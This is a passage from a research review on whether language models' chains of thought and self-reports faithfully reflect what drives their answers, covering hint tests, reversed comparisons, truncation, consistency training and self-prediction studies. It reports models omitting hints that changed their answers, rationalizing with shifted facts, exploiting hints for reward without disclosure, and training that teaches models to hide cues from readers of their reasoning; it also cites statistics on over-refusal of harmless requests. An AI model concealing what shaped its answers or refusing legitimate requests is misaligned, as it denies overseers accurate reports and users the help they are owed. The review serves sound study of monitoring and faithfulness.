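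Successful steering also would not show that the reasoning has no effect on the answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), which concerns factual and logical questions, steers the model at every token after the prompt and uses random directions as a control. This is a good test of whether the direction affects the answer, but the steering also acts on the model while it writes its chain of thought, so the effect could reach the answer through that text.

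Experiments that change the reasoning itself provide better evidence, and those by Ri and colleagues offer evidence that thinking affects how models respond. Switching thinking on changed the usual outcome for up to 30% of requests, depending on the model and the type of request. They also tried starting the thinking with a sentence proposing to think about safety first. With the same requests and weights, this cut compliance with harmful requests from 71% to 31% in Olmo and from 87% to 68% in Qwen.

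However, those words also raised refusals of harmless requests, from 21% to 49% for Olmo and from 6% to 14% for Qwen. With thinking switched on, three of the models tended to comply more with both harmful and harmless requests, while GPT-OSS tended to refuse more of both. Reasoning, especially its opening, can therefore change whether these models refuse, but it mostly made them more or less cautious with both kinds of request rather than better at telling them apart.

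## Reversed questions and hidden hints: do the stated reasons explain the answer?

A probe can sometimes predict a refusal before the model has written any reasoning, but that doesn't show whether the reasons the model then gives are true. Checking the model's other answers is a more direct test, because a reason for one answer also bears on other questions. If a model says a river is not south of a salt flat because the river is in the Northern Hemisphere and the salt flat is in the Southern, it should agree that the salt flat is south of the river.

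### Asking a comparison both ways round

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) built 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?" about places, people, books, films and songs. In each pair, the right answer is yes to one question and no to the other. They chose obscure subjects to make the questions hard.

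The test fails if a question has two readings. For example, one county can be north of another if you compare their centers but not if you compare their northern edges, so a model could defensibly answer no to both the question and its reverse. The researchers therefore had ChatGPT-4o check each question for ambiguity, first alone and then alongside its reverse, and dropped any pair where giving the same answer twice would not be a contradiction. One researcher checked a sample by hand and found that the filter had caught 45 of 56 ambiguous questions and that about 2% of the pairs it kept were still ambiguous. Refining the filter lowered the rates of contradiction, which had ranged from 3.2% to 19.6% in earlier versions, to between 0.04% and 13.5%.

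Each model answered every question ten times, reasoning step by step at temperature 0.7. A pair counted as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to all questions of that type leaned toward yes or no by at least 5 points.
- It did worse on the question whose right answer went against that lean.

The last two conditions help to separate a preference for one word from ordinary ignorance. The rates for some of the models, which date from 2024 and 2025, were:

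| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no thinking | 1.84% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 64,000 thinking tokens | 0.25% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 1,024 thinking tokens | 0.04% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |

Thinking lowered the contradiction rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the rate was lowest with the small thinking budget partly because the model often didn't answer. With that budget, at least one of its ten replies gave no clear yes or no on 27.1% of the questions, compared with 6.5% for the large budget. About 80% of the contradictions under the large budget were on pairs where the model had declined to answer at least once under the small one.

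Rates below 2% are also no higher than the share of ambiguous pairs that got through the filter, so they are weak evidence against the best models. Higher rates are stronger evidence. When Arcuschin and colleagues compared latitudes only between places at nearly the same longitude, and longitudes only between places at nearly the same latitude, GPT-4o-mini was still unfaithful on 9.06% of pairs, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o had no unfaithful pairs.

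### One answer, two arguments

The example of the river and the salt flat comes from this study. Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro in Argentina. It compared their positions on the globe and correctly answered no in 198 of 200 runs (99%). The right answer to the reversed question was yes, but the model answered no in 126 of 200 runs, which left its accuracy at 37%. In many of those replies, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Each argument looks acceptable alone, but the model applied a different standard depending on the order of the names, and it didn't mention this in either argument.

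The facts a model cites can change to fit its answer, which counts against the rival explanation that it recalls different facts each time and bases its answer on them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for instance, could date the film *Taal* to 1999, but when asked for the date of *Puratchikkaaran* with thinking on, it gave years from 1987 to 2013. Yet it answered that *Taal* was the later film in 25 of 25 runs and, when the question was reversed, that *Puratchikkaaran* was later in 23 of 25. The date it cited for *Puratchikkaaran* changed to fit the answer.

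Random recall cannot explain this. Suppose the model recalls a date before 1999 with probability q, whichever question it gets. It should then say yes to the first question with probability q and to the second with probability about 1 − q. The two rates should add up to about 100%, but they add up to 192%.

The pattern could still arise because the wording of a question affects which facts the model recalls. Asking whether *Taal* was later might bring to mind an early date for the other film, which would then determine the answer. Arcuschin and colleagues accept that they have not established whether the recalled facts lead to the answer or the reverse, but they give two reasons to think recall is not the whole explanation. First, in the eight models with at least 30 unfaithful pairs, a median of 18% of those pairs involved a change of argument with no biased change in the facts, as in the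 salt flat example. A median of 52% involved only changed facts.

Their second reason comes from probing Llama-3.3-70B before it began to reason. A probe predicted how strongly the model's answers to each type of question leaned toward yes, and it explained about 67% of the variation on question types it wasn't trained on. That figure is probably somewhat too high, because it comes from the best of many layers and positions. An early lean toward yes could also influence which date the model recalls. Both explanations would then be partly right, because the stated date would lead to the answer and the reasoning would leave out only why the model came up with that date.

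### Planting a hint

Researchers have to infer the bias when they use reversed questions, but in a hint test they put it in the prompt themselves. Miles Turpin and colleagues did this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one of their prompts, the answer to every worked example was (A), and models then wrote reasoning in favor of (A) on a new question without mentioning the pattern.

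The main experiment on models trained to reason is in Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). It added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and measured how often models mentioned a hint in their reasoning when it had influenced their answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that included it. Models that learned to exploit hints for reward through reinforcement learning mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

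Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the design with 12 open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download them, and 498 questions:

1. The model answers the question without a hint.
2. It answers again with a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong option.
3. The hint counts as influential if the answer changes to that option.
4. For those answers only, another model (Claude Sonnet 4) judges whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

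Across 10,276 influenced answers, the reasoning acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time. The rate ran from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and it varied with the hint:

| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata list this as the answer | 69.9% |
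| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorized access | 79.4% |

Some of these answers may have changed by chance, in which case the reasoning had nothing to acknowledge. Young's sixth hint only moved the wrong option to position A, and answers switched to it in just 186 of 5,976 runs, or 3%. If chance produced that many switches for every hint, 186 of the 650 switches credited to the "earlier conversation" hint would be due to chance. Excluding them would raise that hint's acknowledgment rate from 35.5% to about 50%. The same correction would put the "unauthorized access" hint at about 84%, so a large difference would remain.

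The rates also depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Anthropic's study and 74.8% in Young's, which used more explicit hints and a broader standard of acknowledgment. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) used different cues and reported 59% for R1, against 7% for DeepSeek's model without reasoning training. Scoring matters even when the chains are the same. Young's second scoring method, which accepted certain key phrases as proof, gave 97.3% for the professor hint instead of 53.9%, but a chain can mention the professor without saying that his opinion decided the answer. Comparisons within one study, such as the one between DeepSeek's two models, are therefore more informative than any single percentage.

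People who see only the final reply learn much less than those who also see the thinking. In a rough keyword search, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the thinking and 28.6% of the replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%.

### Newer models and cues from tools

*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6, with cues that revealed what the user prefers. In one scenario, about a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees, the cue suggested that the user was liberal or conservative. The cue was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails, and it appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, as it might when an AI agent looks something up.

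The reasoning had to include an explicit intention to fit the answer to the preference, not just a mention of the preference. Among answers that matched the preference, every model's reasoning included this intention less often when the cue came from a tool result instead of a user message, and less often when the model had to infer the preference from raw material. The gap between user messages and tool results ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close this gap.

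Some answers may have matched the cue by chance. Between 43% and 58% of answers matched the preference, depending on the condition, and a model that picked one of the two sides at random would match about half the time. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by using only scenarios where the model took neither side without a cue. But if cues from tools had less influence, more of the matches would be coincidences, and there would be less influence for the reasoning to mention.

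### What silence about a hint means

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to hint tests on the grounds that an explanation can be incomplete without being false. A network's computation is spread over many parallel steps, so any account of it in words has to leave something out. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, also considers complete faithfulness a very demanding standard. METR suggests treating the chain more as a scratchpad the model uses for memory and planning than as a story about its reasoning.

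The objection is fair for minor influences but less convincing when a hint has changed the answer, because that is what a reader checking the answer most needs to know.

A model that leaves out the hint may still have reached its answer through the steps it wrote, rather than inventing them afterwards. An Alignment Forum post, *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, proposes that a hint can nudge many small choices as the model writes. If the prompt includes a professor's preference for B, the model might look harder for evidence for B and examine C less closely. Each step could then contribute to the answer, and someone checking the logic might find no error, even though the chain never mentions the professor.

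### Cutting the reasoning short

Truncation tests check whether the answer depends on the written steps at all. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut a model's chains of thought after each sentence and had it answer from what was left. They also inserted mistakes into the chains. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, which gives 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the chain, the model calculated 6% and then chose 4.67%, a wrong option.

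The table gives results for four of their eight tasks. The middle columns show roughly how often the answer changed, averaged over the places where they cut the chain or inserted the mistake.

| Task | Chain cut short | Mistake added | Accuracy without → with chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 44% | 52% | 28% → 43% |
| Logic questions (LogiQA) | 26% | 31% | 42% → 43% |
| Text completion (HellaSwag) | 12% | 23% | 71% → 66% |
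| Easy school science (ARC) | 2% | 7% | 96% → 96% |

The model relied on its reasoning most in algebra, where it did badly without reasoning. On the logic questions, the reasoning often changed the answer but hardly improved accuracy, so a model can rely on its reasoning without benefiting from it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarizes later work with a similar pattern, in which reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to get the answer. Otherwise, models can keep writing long after their answer is fixed.

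Truncation also can't detect a hint's influence. If the professor's opinion shapes the steps and the steps determine the answer, cutting the chain will change the answer, so the chain will look faithful on this test even if it fails the hint test.

### Strong and weak first guesses

Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, studied how a model's first guess affects its reasoning, using three models with seven or eight billion parameters. They took the probabilities of the answer options before any reasoning as the model's prior belief. To measure how weak the belief was, they used entropy, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

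H = −(1 / log n) Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here n is the number of options and pᵢ is the probability of option i. If one of five options has a probability of 0.9 and the others share the rest equally, H is about 0.29. If the probabilities are 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, H is about 0.94, which indicates a weak belief.

Models mostly kept their strong beliefs after reasoning, even when those beliefs were wrong. In the main case, Mistral-7B answering common-sense questions, strong beliefs were associated with shorter reasoning chains that supported the preferred option and did less to rule out the others. When beliefs were weak, the reasoning more often supported one option while the model chose another. Four other language models voted on which option each chain supported.

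Wan and colleagues call this second failure unfaithfulness, but it differs from what hint tests detect. When a model's belief is strong, its chain and answer usually agree, so it looks faithful by their measure. Yet post-hoc rationalization seems most likely in these cases, because the chain tends to support the answer the model already favored. When the belief is weak, several options are nearly tied, and a small disturbance after the reasoning could change the answer. These are correlations, and features of the questions could contribute to both the weak beliefs and the mismatches between chain and answer.

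### Training a model to ignore a cue

If a cue changes an answer that it shouldn't, one remedy is to train the model to answer as if the cue were absent. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, had GPT-3.5 reason through questions without a cue. They then added a cue to each question, such as a user's suggestion that B is right, and trained the model to produce its original response y by minimizing

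L = −log P(y | question with cue)

Before training, suggesting a wrong option made the model choose it 23 percentage points more often. After training, the effect was 3 points, compared with 16 for a control model trained without cues. Across eight other kinds of bias, the average effect fell from 43 to 27 points.

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), Irpan, Turner and colleagues applied the method to Google's Gemma models and to Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking off. They also tried training the network so that its hidden states, instead of its words, matched those it produces without the cue. The two versions were about equally good at stopping models from agreeing with users' mistakes.

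This training teaches a model to ignore the cue, but not to report it. The model wrote y without seeing a cue, so the formula penalizes any response that mentions one. Chua and colleagues manually checked GPT-3.5 answers that matched the user's suggestion and found that 4% mentioned the suggestion before training and none did afterwards. Omitting the cue is accurate if it no longer has any effect, but is a concern in answers that the cue still changes.

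Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, found that after the standard training, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS 20B mentioned the cue much less often even when their answer had switched to the one it suggested. Chance might explain part of the drop, because once a cue has less influence, a larger share of the remaining switches are random and there is no influence to mention. But in GPT-OSS, mentions also fell for cues the training had not covered, even though their average influence did not fall significantly. This is the best evidence that the training taught models not to mention cues, separately from teaching them to resist cues.

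Their alternative rewards only the final answers. It samples many responses and compares p, the share that follow the cue, with p₀, the share that give the same answer without it. Each response gets the reward

r = −(p − p₀)(T − p)

where T is 1 if the response follows the cue and 0 if it doesn't. With p = 0.40 and p₀ = 0.05, following the cue earns −0.21 and resisting it earns +0.14, whatever the reasoning mentions. On cues outside the training, this matched the standard method's effect in Llama and beat it in GPT-OSS, without significantly reducing mentions of any of them. For the cue used in training, however, GPT-OSS did mention it less.

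Neither approach teaches a model when to follow a cue. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compared four kinds of consistency training on two small models that answered without reasoning. When the cue came before the answer options, training reduced the influence of correct suggestions about as much as that of wrong ones. Before training, a few attention heads, which carry information between words, had passed the cue on to the answer. The same heads still accounted for most of the errors that cues caused after training.

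### More consistent but less faithful, and the reverse

Llama 3.1 8B became more consistent but less faithful after the standard training. Its answers depended less on whether a cue was present, but when a cue did change an answer, the model's reasoning was less likely to mention the cue.

DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale is an example of the opposite. Every influenced answer in Young's test is inconsistent by definition, because the model chose one option without the hint and another with it. DeepSeek's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 89.9% of its influenced answers. Chua and colleagues describe faithfulness as a different kind of consistency, between a model's explanation and its behavior. Reasoning that gives a professor's opinion as the basis for an answer meets that standard, because a reader could predict from it that the answer might change if the opinion were removed.

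## Predicting one's own behaviour

Faithful reasoning lets a reader predict what a model would do in other cases. Researchers can also ask the model to predict its own behaviour in those cases, then run it on them to check the predictions. Most of these experiments forbid a written chain of thought, because the model could otherwise write out its answer first and then describe it.

### Training models to predict their own answers

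Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, first gave a model an ordinary prompt, such as a list of countries to continue, and recorded its answer at temperature 0. In a separate conversation, they quoted the prompt and asked about a property of the answer the model would give. For example, they asked for its second letter or first word, or whether the model would choose the option that makes more money. They didn't ask for the answer itself, because a model could get that right by ignoring the words around the quoted prompt and answering the prompt directly.

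Before they were trained to predict their own answers, models did about as well as a rule that always names the most common property. Binder and colleagues therefore trained each model on about 30,000 questions about its own answers, using prompts from six datasets, and tested it on prompts from six others. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. Part of that rise may come from fewer refusals, since untrained models refused to answer about half of these questions and each refusal counted as a wrong prediction.

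The main test compares how well a model predicts its own behaviour with how well a second model predicts it. Binder and colleagues trained both models on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour, then asked each to predict the first model's answers to new prompts.

| Model to predict | Its own accuracy | The other model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
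| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the other model did, so the gap can't come from one of them being better at prediction in general. More training data didn't close the gap. In a separate test, GPT-4o was trained on Llama's answers, and its accuracy levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself was only 0.8 points.

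The models trained to predict another model's behaviour may have been at a slight disadvantage, because their questions also said "you" even though the correct answers came from the other model. Binder and colleagues assumed that thousands of training examples would overcome this, but when a reader raised it under their forum post, *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, they replied that they had not tested it.

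### Calibrated predictions and a changed model

The training examples contained only each model's answer at temperature 0, so they did not show its second or third choice. Binder and colleagues checked whether the models' predictions reflected those choices anyway, by sampling answers and predictions 20 times each at temperature 1. Suppose a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. If its predictions are calibrated, it will give "a" as the second letter of its answer 70% of the time and "e" 30%.

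For the second letters of animal names, the average gap between Llama's predictions and its behaviour fell from 23.0 percentage points before training to 8.7 afterwards. Cross-training, in which one model learns to predict another, left a gap of 21.3. GPT-4o also showed an advantage in predicting itself on several properties, but Llama showed none on questions about an ethical choice or which set of options would include its answer.

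Another experiment tested whether a model had merely memorized facts about itself, which would go out of date if its behaviour changed. Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o they had trained to predict itself and trained it further on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This further training included no questions about hypothetical behaviour. On new prompts where the model's answers had changed, its predictions matched the new answers 35.4% of the time and the old ones 21.7%. GPT-4 gave a similar result.

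This is good evidence that the models were not relying on memorized facts, because nothing in the second round of training showed them how to describe their new behaviour. But their ability to predict themselves was fragile, and they lost it when the researchers used more of Claude's answers.

### Long answers and broad tendencies

The trained models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting properties of their longer answers, such as whether a film review they were about to write would be positive, what they would call a story's main character, or how long their reply would be. Training also did little for other kinds of self-knowledge. On a broad test of what models know about themselves and their situation, GPT-4o scored 0.48 after self-prediction training and 0.49 after control training on similar tasks. It improved only on a subtask about predicting its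 own tokens, which closely resembles the training.

On one question, self-training produced good predictions but gave no advantage. Llama was 74.5% accurate at predicting whether it would change its answer if the user asked "Are you sure?", while GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, was 76.5% accurate.

A commenter on the forum post considered the film reviews the more telling failure. Someone who hates violent films can predict that they would give a slasher film a bad review without writing the review, because they know this general fact about themselves. A model that really knows its own character should be able to do the same. Someone pointed out in reply that another model could learn such a trait from the same record of behaviour, so knowing it might not require privileged access.

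Later evidence supports that reply. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models to predict how often they would behave in certain ways. When the models had only an abstract description of the behaviour, their predictions barely correlated with the measured rates (0.04). Giving each model its own measured history raised the correlation to 0.19, but an outside analyst, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 0.28 with the same history. The models were also no better at interpreting their own histories than those of other models. So for broad tendencies, the useful information was in the record, which an outside analyst could also use.

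### Simulating an answer internally and on the page

Binder and colleagues suggest that their models succeed by self-simulation. In their illustration, a model is given the unfinished sentence "Near the summits of Mount" and asked for the second letter of its own continuation. A middle layer computes the word the model would have written, "Fuji". A later layer extracts the "u", and the model writes only that letter. Both steps happen while the network computes a single token.

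The researchers did not look inside the models to confirm that they simulate their own answers, but this would explain much of what they found. If the network computes how likely "cat", "bear" and "bat" each are, it can make calibrated predictions without having been trained on its second choices. If its behaviour changes, the simulated answer changes too. A whole film review is probably too much to compute before writing the first token. GPT-3.5's weak result is also consistent with simulation, since it could reproduce its own answers fairly well but had trouble extracting a property from them.

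A model that may use a chain of thought can predict a property of its answer by writing the answer out first. Asked "What would the second letter of your answer be?", it writes "I would answer Fuji. The second letter is u." The prediction is correct if the model spells the word correctly and gives the same answer when asked the original question. Greedy decoding largely guarantees this repeat consistency, and the spelling depends only on the word. An outside reader who sees the chain can name the letter as reliably as the model can, so a correct prediction is not evidence of privileged access.

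In the animal example, suppose the model samples at a higher temperature. It writes down one animal, reads off the second letter, and later answers the real prompt with a fresh sample. The two letters match 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. A model that knew its own tendencies and always predicted "a" would do better, at 70%. The model could close the gap by writing many animals and counting the letters, but anyone with the transcript could then make the same prediction. Internal simulation leaves no such text, so it reveals more about the model.

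Binder and colleagues gave a different reason for forbidding a chain of thought. They hypothesized that basic introspective abilities do not depend on it, and they left introspection with written reasoning for later work. The ban probably worked in their experiment, because the answer had to be a single letter, a word, or "true" or "false", and anything else counted as wrong. An instruction alone is less reliable, since Ariel and colleagues found that models often reason when told to answer directly.

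### A rephrased question

Several readers of the forum post doubted that the result involved introspection. They thought training had taught the models to ignore the words "if you were asked", so that a model treats a question about the second letter of its next country as "What is the second letter of the next country in this list?" Answering that would take two steps of reasoning but no introspection, like naming the mother of the 42nd US president without first writing "Bill Clinton". A model would also agree with itself about the next country more often than another model would agree with it.

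The authors accepted that the hypothetical wording might not matter, but argued that the two examples differ in where the facts come from. Any capable model can learn who Clinton's mother was from ordinary training text, but no text records which country Llama would add to a list, and GPT-4o could not predict it well even after being trained on thousands of Llama's answers.

Both sides describe self-simulation but disagree about whether to call it introspection. The readers are right that the model need not represent the country as *its own* answer, but the prediction can still be informative, as the paper claims. If a model correctly predicts that it would pick the more profitable of two options, someone who hasn't run the model learns something about how it behaves.

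### Predicting a verdict before reasoning about it

Self-simulation in a single step should become harder when the answer comes at the end of a long chain of thought. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, included such a task in a set of tests called Introspect-Bench. They generated 750 moral dilemmas with two options each, and kept the 196 on which three judge models disagreed most. They then collected three estimates of how likely a model was to choose each option:

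- p, its probabilities after reasoning step by step, averaged over ten runs.
- p′, its prediction, without reasoning, of the probabilities it would give after reasoning.
- p\*, the probabilities it gave when asked to answer the dilemma directly.

The direct answer is an important baseline. Reasoning seldom changed the verdicts on Madur's dilemmas, so a model could often predict its later verdict just by reporting its current one. To show that it knows more, its prediction has to be closer to p than its direct answer is. Naphade and colleagues measured closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

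KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here q is either p′ or p\*, and the sum runs over the two options. The result is zero if q equals p and grows as the difference between them increases. For GPT-5.2, the prediction was on average much closer to p than the direct answer was. Naphade and colleagues conclude that the model has access to its long-term behaviour without having to reason it out.

That conclusion needs another baseline, because the measure heavily penalizes overconfidence. Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 70% after reasoning and 95% when answering directly. The divergence of its direct answer is 0.32. If being asked for a prediction only makes the model more cautious, so that it answers 60%, the divergence falls to 0.02. Answering 50% for every dilemma would give a divergence of 0.08 in this case and requires no self-knowledge. Comparing GPT-5.2's predictions with a constant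 50%, and with its direct answers all moved closer to 50%, would show whether caution explains the result.

The prediction prompt also mentions a detailed, step-by-step process and includes an instruction to focus on the model's "specific biases and tendencies", while the direct prompt has neither. This difference may lead to a more careful analysis of the dilemma. Naphade and colleagues found some support for that in Qwen3-32B, where the prediction prompt spread the network's attention more evenly over the text in one late layer. Copying that attention pattern into the direct run accounted for 23.9% of the difference between the two answers. They conjecture that the wider attention produces a broader analysis of the dilemma, as a chain of thought would. If so, the answers may differ because the model analyses the dilemma a little more thoroughly, not because it reasons about itself. Testing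 a prompt that requests a careful snap judgment, without mentioning the model's future self, would help to separate these explanations.

The benchmark also had models predict particular words of their replies, recognize which wording of a prompt had produced a given reply, and guess a secret word from their own clues. All the models scored above 90% on the last task, which was too easy to distinguish them. Scores on verdict prediction ranged from 54% to 70%, with Llama 3.3 70B scoring highest. Across the tasks, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021), without special training. However, the other models had not been trained on the target model's behaviour, so they were a weaker comparison than those in Binder and colleagues' test.

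### Reporting the weights behind a choice

Predicting an answer doesn't require knowing why one would give it. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether models could report what drove their choices. They invented 100 characters, each of whom made one kind of decision. Macbeth, for instance, was always choosing between condos that differed in five attributes, such as ceiling height and floor area. Each attribute had a random weight between −100 and +100, and the character chose the option with the higher total:

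score = ω₁x₁ + ω₂x₂ + … + ω₅x₅

Here ωᵢ is the weight of an attribute and xᵢ is its value on a common scale. Suppose only two attributes matter, ceiling height with a weight of +80 and floor area with a weight of −40. A condo with values of 0.9 and 0.8 scores 72 − 32 = 40. A condo with values of 0.4 and 0.1 scores 32 − 4 = 28, so Macbeth chooses the first condo.

Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the weights behind those choices. They then used each model's choices between new pairs of options to estimate the weights it had learned. In separate conversations, they asked the model to imagine making a choice and to report only how heavily it was weighing each attribute. The table gives the correlations between the reported weights and those estimated from the models' choices.

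| Reports | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, before learning the characters' choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After practice at reporting other characters' weights | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The first row rules out common sense as the explanation, since a model that guessed from what people usually like in a condo would have done no better than the original models. In the last row, the models practised on correct reports for half of the characters and were tested on the other half. After this practice, GPT-4o's reports accounted for about 55% of the variation in the weights, up from about 29%. The best result Plunkett and colleagues cite for people reporting their own weights is a correlation of about 0.80.

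Practice also helped with characters whose choices the models had not been trained on, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o-mini. Common sense is harder to rule out as an explanation here, because the models' untrained choices already reflect general ideas about what such a character would want, and another model could guess many of the weights from the same ideas.

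Self-simulation is a less obvious explanation for these reports than for predictions of a second letter. The model could infer little about five weights from one simulated choice, so it would have to simulate many and work backwards from them. It could do this in writing with a chain of thought, by inventing pairs of condos, choosing between them and looking for a pattern. Plunkett and colleagues prevented this by asking for the weights alone.

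Plunkett and colleagues did not test whether a second model could report the weights as accurately after studying the same 50 choices per character and practicing in the same way. It might do just as well, because the researchers themselves measured the weights from the model's choices. Singh and colleagues note that any privileged access here holds only relative to an observer who cannot sample those choices. Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether the models introspected. Learning to choose like Macbeth may also have taught the models to describe Macbeth's preferences without introspecting.

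### Similar models predict each other

In Binder and colleagues' test, the outsider was always a different model, usually from a different company. It may have done worse because its usual behaviour differed from the target's, not because it lacked access to the target's inner states. Song, Mahowald and Hu tested this explanation in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), using 21 downloadable models, some of which differed only in the random numbers that started their training.

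Song and colleagues measured each model's knowledge of grammar in two ways. The direct measure compares the probabilities a model gives to two sentences, such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks":

Δ = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

The second measure comes from asking the model which sentence is better English and comparing the probabilities of its possible replies. If models introspect, a model's replies should match its own Δ better than they match the Δ of a very similar model.

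A model's replies matched the Δ of a near-twin about as well as its own, and the Δ of less similar models somewhat less well. Once the researchers took similarity into account, the replies matched the model's own Δ, if anything, less well than expected. A second experiment, on which of two words better continues a text, gave the same result. Even within one model, the two measures of grammar never correlated above 0.25, although both usually identified the grammatical sentence.

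These models had no training in self-prediction, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that other settings might give a positive result. They also asked the models about English rather than about themselves. A model need not draw on its own probabilities to say which sentence is better, so a mismatch between its answers and those probabilities is weak evidence about how it would answer questions about itself.

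The similarity explanation still applies to the comparisons of models by Binder and colleagues and in Introspect-Bench, because neither included nearly identical models. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its answers help others predict its behaviour more than another model's explanations do. The similarity explanation also affects this result, because all the substitute explanations came from other model families. It doesn't affect Plunkett and colleagues' result, because that doesn't rest on a comparison between models.

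But similarity and self-simulation are compatible. Suppose a model similar to Llama gives the same answer as Llama to 90% of prompts. When asked to predict Llama's answer, it could simulate its own and be right almost as often as Llama itself. A predictor that works by self-simulation will do better the more it resembles its target, and best when it is the target. Finding that a model has no advantage in predicting itself beyond what similarity explains would therefore count against a special channel for self-knowledge, but not against self-simulation.

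The experiment with the changed GPT-4o helps here because the old and new versions were similar, and the test used only prompts where their answers differed. The predictions tracked the behaviour of the version making them. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey interprets the two sets of results together in much the same way. He concludes that language models do model themselves better than others can, because they have access to their own learned concepts, but that this does not demonstrate explicit awareness of their own processing.

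The advantage in predicting one's own behaviour may not be general either. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on claims about their own and each other's behaviour when a prompt changes, and each model predicted the other as accurately as the other predicted itself. The models come from different families, so one would have expected a gap under the similarity explanation too.

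### A classifier that sees only the input

Singh and colleagues raise a different problem. The answer to a question about a model's inner states may be obvious from the text. They re-examined an experiment by Li Ji-An and colleagues, who had sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's hidden states, shown the model some sentences with their labels, and asked it to label new ones. Llama-3.1-8B did better than chance. But a simple classifier did as well or better from the sentences' words alone, using the numbers that the model looks up for each word before it does any processing. When Singh and colleagues made the labels arbitrary, so that they no longer followed the meaning of the sentences, Llama's accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the more common label.

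They found the same in a second experiment, by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, which tested cases where a prompt contradicts what a model has learned. If a prompt claims that Rome is the capital of France, a model's hidden states may favor Paris or Rome to different degrees. The models had to predict how strongly their own states favored each answer, choosing from three categories. Llama-3-70B was right 46% of the time about the true answer and 54% about the false one. A classifier that saw only words such as "France" and "Rome" was right 50% and 55% of the time. It also beat Gemma-3-27B by eight or nine percentage points.

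This criticism doesn't apply to Binder and colleagues' main result, because the other models saw the same questions as the target model and were trained on its answers, yet still predicted its behaviour less accurately than it did. Nor does it apply to Plunkett and colleagues' first experiment, where the weights were random and couldn't be inferred from the question. It applies more to Introspect-Bench, where other models saw the same dilemmas but not the target model's past verdicts. A classifier trained on those verdicts might predict the next one from the wording of the dilemma, and would be a stronger comparison.

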